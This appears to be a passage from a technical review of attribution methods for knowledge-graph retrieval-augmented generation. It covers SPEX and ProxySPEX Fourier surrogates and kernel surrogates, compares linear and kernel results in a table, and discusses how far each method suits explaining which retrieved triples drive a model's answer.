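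*SPEX* uses Fourier terms instead of presence terms, which are 1 only when a whole set of facts is present, as in the pairwise regression. Presence terms can amplify noise. Calculating the coefficient of one exactly for six components means adding and subtracting 64 scores, so independent noise of 0.03 in each score becomes 0.24 in the result. A Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, which reduces noise. After fitting the surrogate, SPEX can convert it to presence terms, which are easier to read, or to Shapley values.

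ProxySPEX first fits boosted decision trees to the scores. A tree splits on whether one component is present, then another, so a single branch can represent a combination of facts. The program then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees, and about 200 are enough. The number of masks is $\alpha\,d\log_2 d$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, that is about 86 masks for 20 components and 282 for 50. SPEX needs a large $\alpha$ to match an ordinary Lasso, so Lasso may be the better choice when only a few masks can be run.

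None of the KG-RAG explainers described so far uses either method. Retrieved graphs seem a promising place to try them, since they often contain chains and duplicate facts and have a modest number of components. With ten components, running all 1,024 masks gives every Fourier coefficient directly, so no search is needed.

### Kernel surrogates

Zhang and colleagues replace the linear surrogate with one that predicts the score of a new mask from the scores of similar masks. (The word "kernel" here refers to the measure of similarity between any two masks, not to the weights in LIME's regression.) The similarity between masks $z$ and $z'$ is

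$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\big(-\gamma\lVert z-z'\rVert^2\big)$$

For lists of ones and zeros, the squared distance is the number of components on which two masks differ, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls as that number grows. The prediction for a new mask is a weighted sum of its similarities to all the measured masks. A ridge penalty keeps the weights small. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out masks, sets both the penalty and $\gamma$. This surrogate can represent interactions among any number of components without a separate term for each interaction.

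The researchers tested it on a different problem, which was to measure how training tasks, or examples in a prompt, affect a model's performance. They compared the predicted and actual results for random subsets using rank correlation:

| Test | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment examples in a prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
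| Coin-flip examples in a prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The abstract reports a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out results. That figure matches the average relative gain in this table, but the table covers predictions for random subsets rather than leave-one-out effects. The largest gain, on modular addition, is the least certain because the kernel surrogate's result had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs.

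The two prompt tests are closest to KG-RAG, because they also involve choosing what to include in a language model's prompt. But examples of a task aren't linked as triples are, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test knowledge graphs. The method saves computation mainly by using gradients to estimate the effect of retraining a model on each subset. That saving doesn't fully carry over to KG-RAG, which needs no retraining, only a new run of the model for each mask. Fitting the surrogate afterwards takes little computation, so anyone with the masks and scores from a linear explanation could try it on the same data.

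A kernel surrogate does not give each item a coefficient, so Zhang and colleagues score an item by averaging the surrogate's predictions for random subsets that contain it. If each subset keeps half the items, this average equals the overall mean prediction plus half of the item's coefficient in a linear model fitted to the surrogate's predictions with equal weights. The ranking is therefore the same as that linear model's, and again does not show interactions. To find out whether two triples can replace each other, the user has to compare the surrogate's predictions with each one missing and with both missing, then run the language model on those three graphs to confirm the result.
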